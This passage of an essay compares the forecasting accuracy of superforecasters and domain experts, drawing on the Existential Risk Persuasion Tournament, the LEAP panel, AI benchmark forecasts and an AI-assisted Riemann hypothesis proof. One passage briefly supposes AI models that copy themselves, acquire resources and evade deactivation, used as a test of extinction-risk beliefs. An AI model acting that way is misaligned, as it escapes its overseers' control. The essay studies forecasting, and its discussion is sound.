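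If Manheim is right, many comparisons with experts partly measure who has more free time. The stability of superforecasters' rankings from year to year doesn't refute him, because diligent people tend to stay diligent. He concluded that superforecasters stay good for as long as they keep doing the work, not that anyone should ignore them. He also didn't think that paying people to update more often would necessarily make them as accurate as those who do it unprompted.

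The objection by Good Judgment's Hatch that superforecasters were missing applies to every comparison in the table above. He also argued that the aim should be to use both superforecasters and experts. His company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it benefits if clients see them as a complement to the experts they already have. The disease contest partly supports his view, because the people with both kinds of skill did best. But that is evidence for training experts to forecast, and a team that mixes specialists with generalists might not do as well as people who have both skills.

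In his comment on the review, Ruhl saw forecasting platforms mainly as a way to find the real experts, and a more reliable one than looking for a PhD. DellaVigna and Pope's results partly support this view. Citations, academic rank and field did not predict which academics would forecast well. Demonstrated ability did help identify accurate forecasters, but less so among experts than non-experts, so a track record may be less useful for identifying accurate specialists than Ruhl hoped.

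### The authors' second look in 2023

Leech and Yagudin later suspected that the best forecasters lead untrained experts by 10 percent or more. This does not conflict much with the 3 percent figure, which came from experts who had volunteered for a forecasting contest, since untrained experts would probably do worse. The Institute for Progress essay also gives weight to Metaculus users' success on COVID-19, and to the possibility that professional obligations stop experts from stating their real opinions.

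Arb's review also includes a case that favors the experts. US intelligence was calling the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine notable in early December 2021, while Metaculus users didn't put it above 50 percent until mid-February 2022.

Arb Research doesn't show how it arrived at 10 percent, and the available results vary too much to establish that figure. The forecasters' lead was about 3 percent in the disease contest, about 10 percent (not statistically significant) in the comparison of the two intelligence markets, and about 55 percent on Metaculus's four scored probability questions about COVID-19.

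## Whether to trust superforecasters on AI

Leech and Yagudin tentatively suggested, with 40 percent confidence, that AI forecasting should rely less on generalists and more on machine-learning practitioners who like forecasting. Their main reason was that people need to understand things like scaling laws to predict them. Scaling laws link a model's performance to its size, training data and computing power. Leech and Yagudin also argued that generalists had no clearly established lead over experts, which removes a reason to prefer superforecasters but doesn't show that practitioners forecast better. Finally, they hoped that involving machine-learning researchers would make the profession less averse to forecasting projects. That might help with recruitment, but it isn't a reason to expect better forecasts from them. Under this proposal, organisers would still choose practitioners by their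 forecasting results rather than their credentials.

One argument for trusting superforecasters on AI is that people's beliefs about AI influence whether they become experts in it. Someone who expects AI to transform the world is more likely to work on building it, and someone who fears it is more likely to study its dangers. People who think the subject is overrated mostly work on something else. A survey of experts may therefore measure the beliefs that drew them into the field. Their funding and standing also depend on AI being important, while most superforecasters' careers don't depend on the answer. Superforecasters can read the experts' arguments before forecasting, and they have a long record of scored forecasts. For a policymaker who can't judge a technical dispute about neural networks, that record may be the best available evidence about whom to believe.

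But superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions about world politics that closed within months. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), nobody has yet worked out how to extend the methods behind that record to long-range questions, and the most important questions about AI are long-range.

### A factor of eight on extinction

Superforecasters and experts disagreed sharply in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects including AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

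According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent (about 1 in 260), while the median expert put it at 3 percent (about 1 in 33). Months of structured debate hardly narrowed the gap. A government's decision could depend on which group it believes, since an expensive safety rule might be worth its cost at 1 in 33 but not at 1 in 260.

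In the EA Forum discussion of the results, one commenter argued that Tetlock's work had already shown that superforecasters predict much better than domain experts, so everyone should revise their views on AI risk toward the superforecasters'. Others replied that this was unproven, because the famous 30 percent result compared groups whose forecasts were combined using different aggregation methods. One of these commenters cited Leech and Yagudin's review on this point. The reply defeats the argument for automatically deferring to superforecasters, but it is not a reason to prefer the experts' 3 percent.

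Commenters also argued about selection effects. One noted that 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruists have worried about AI for years, so the expert sample may have been unusually alarmed. Selection could also make the superforecasters less worried, because good forecasters who come to think AI is very dangerous may leave general forecasting to work on AI safety. Commenters pointed to Samotsvety, Yagudin's group, as good forecasters who gave much higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the typical XPT superforecaster, although the two groups were not answering identical questions.

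Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, was also undecided in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger said superforecasters might know too little about the subject, or experts might be biased towards high estimates. He also warned that researchers don't know how to elicit very small probabilities. In the tournament's data, the public's typical answer to an extinction question went from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the institute changed the wording. Wording presumably affects specialists and superforecasters less, but their disagreement, between 0.38 and 3 percent, is far smaller than that shift.

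The gap was also proportionally smaller for less extreme events. Karger reported that experts put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20 and 9 percent.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

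This was a better comparison than most of the earlier ones. Both groups were large and answered the same questions over the same months, though only the superforecasters were selected for past accuracy. But the questions didn't distinguish well between skilled forecasters. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that assumed no change and another that continued the existing trend both did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

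The two groups' forecasts diverged on AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what actually happened. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test across dozens of subjects, and QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
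| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but neither group did well. If the Olympiad is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score would be about 1.67 and the superforecasters' about 1.91, where 2 is the worst possible score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on tests including MATH in a forecasting experiment on AI benchmarks, which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023.

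The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the four outcomes are related. The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four depended heavily on language models improving faster than people expected, so anyone who foresaw that in 2022 would have done well on the whole set. If the four amount to one observation, the evidence favours the experts by about three to one. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts had the better picture of AI progress. The true figure is probably in between, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how the participants thought the outcomes were linked.

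The climate questions give a further reason for caution. Both groups underestimated the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year. Superforecasters forecast 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. On both questions, as on AI, the superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts, but here that made them more accurate. The AI results may therefore reflect a general habit of expecting slow change, which is often sensible but made the superforecasters less accurate in a field that was moving unusually fast.

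### Why a better score doesn't settle the risk

The most accurate forecasters disagreed about the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks, none of them statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed, that would have been some reason to adopt their estimates, but a policymaker who kept only those participants would still face the disagreement.

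In a separate project, finished by September 2024, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them spend perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. The worried participants were all domain experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the worried group put the risk by 2100 at about 25 percent and the sceptics put it at about 0.1 percent. Each side came to understand the other's arguments, but they barely converged.

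The two groups agreed about AI's capabilities, though. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95 percent of economically relevant domains. So even if AI is progressing faster than superforecasters expected, that does not show they are wrong about extinction. Someone can expect very powerful AI and still think people will keep control of it, or that serious harm would take longer than a few decades.

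Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance to a group of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. These outcomes included extinction, but also a halving of the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers could change their minds, but they expected the best one to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

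The sceptics' answers to one of these questions show why. They said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent if independent testers found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. But they gave this finding only about a 1 percent chance, so on average they expected hardly any change in their estimate.

### The panel that began in 2025

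The institute's more recent Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has repeatedly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of about 60 superforecasters and 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations.

In the first three surveys, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed. On questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress, their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable 69 percent of the time. Superforecasters expected less progress in 26 percent of cases and more in 4 percent. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20 percent of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8 percent. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45 percent of the revenue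 from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25 percent.

Since then the superforecasters have moved further than the experts. In its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Participants answered on a ten-level scale, with credit cards, a "technology of the decade", at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which shrank the gap between them by about half in nine months.

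On some questions, superforecasters now expect AI to arrive sooner than experts do. The median forecast in both groups was an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming panelists do reach that agreement, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts expected AI to reach an 80 percent success rate in 2030 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, while superforecasters expected this in 2028.

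This fits Manheim's view that frequent updating is much of what makes superforecasters good. It also makes the 2022 figures a poor guide to what superforecasters think in 2026, at least about the speed of progress. (The eighth survey's questions about impact and timelines don't reveal whether their estimate of extinction has risen too.)

Early evidence suggests that the panel was again too cautious. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The model solved five of 15 problems, so each problem is worth almost seven points, but a forecast for 2030 that came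 true within months is still a bad miss.

Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with a measure from METR, which tests AI models. METR estimates the longest software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Both medians were probably too low, and they were too close together for the outcome to show which group was more accurate.

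### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

In its second survey, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, and mathematicians had solved only one. The survey ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, and 277 experts and 58 superforecasters responded, according to FRI's *Wave 2* (2025). The median expert gave a 10 percent chance by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Superforecasters gave similar answers. For 2030, FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports medians of 20.4 percent for experts and 20.5 percent for superforecasters.

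About 14 months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November 2026 and released it as roughly 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

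The mathematics is done, but the forecasting question requires more than a solution. Murphy and colleagues require credible reports from the Clay Institute that a solution has been found, either by AI or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. Most of a panel of five specialists must then agree that the AI-assisted part was original and important, and that it probably could not have been produced without AI. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That is promising for a "yes", but the specialists would still have to judge whether he or someone else would have found the step without AI.

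In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, published on 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement of a formally verified proof a moment of "enormous historic significance". It also said that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous, and defended its own "unhurried" evaluation. On a generous reading, this could count as the report that the question requires, though a strict reader would wait for a formal decision.

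Some forecasters read the terms very strictly. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave only 2 percent for 2027. He took "solved" to mean that a solution had met the Clay Institute's conditions for the prize, which include at least two years since publication. On that reading, a proof from November 2026 can't count until late 2028 at the earliest. But the question's written terms mention neither the prize money nor the waiting period. Mayland's 2 percent was therefore mostly a forecast of whether the prize conditions would be met in time. His 40 percent for 2030, about twice either group's median, is a better guide to what he expected of AI.

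The institute's decision won't show whether experts or superforecasters are better. If the 2030 question resolves "yes", the median expert forecast will have a Brier score of 1.27 and the median superforecaster forecast 1.26. The differences within each group are much larger, so on this question choosing the right expert would matter far more than choosing between the groups. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50 percent for 2030, which would score 0.50 or better, and another quarter gave 10 percent or less, which would score 1.62 or worse.

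Knowing mathematics did not guarantee a good forecast. One mathematician on the panel, citing professional expertise, wrote that current AI seemed unable to do this kind of creative work at all. Many of the more optimistic forecasters relied instead on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Mayland said his judgment of that remark influenced his own forecast most.

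Knowing machine learning also doesn't seem to have led people to different forecasts. Across LEAP's first three surveys, the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. It found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8 percent, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. This counts against Leech and Yagudin's main reason for recruiting practitioners, since a real advantage from technical understanding should usually produce different forecasts. But they wanted practitioners who enjoy forecasting and have proved good at it, whereas the institute recruited its experts for their standing in their fields. The institute plans to use LEAP's resolved questions to identify the most accurate individuals, which would make it possible to test the group Leech and Yagudin had in mind.
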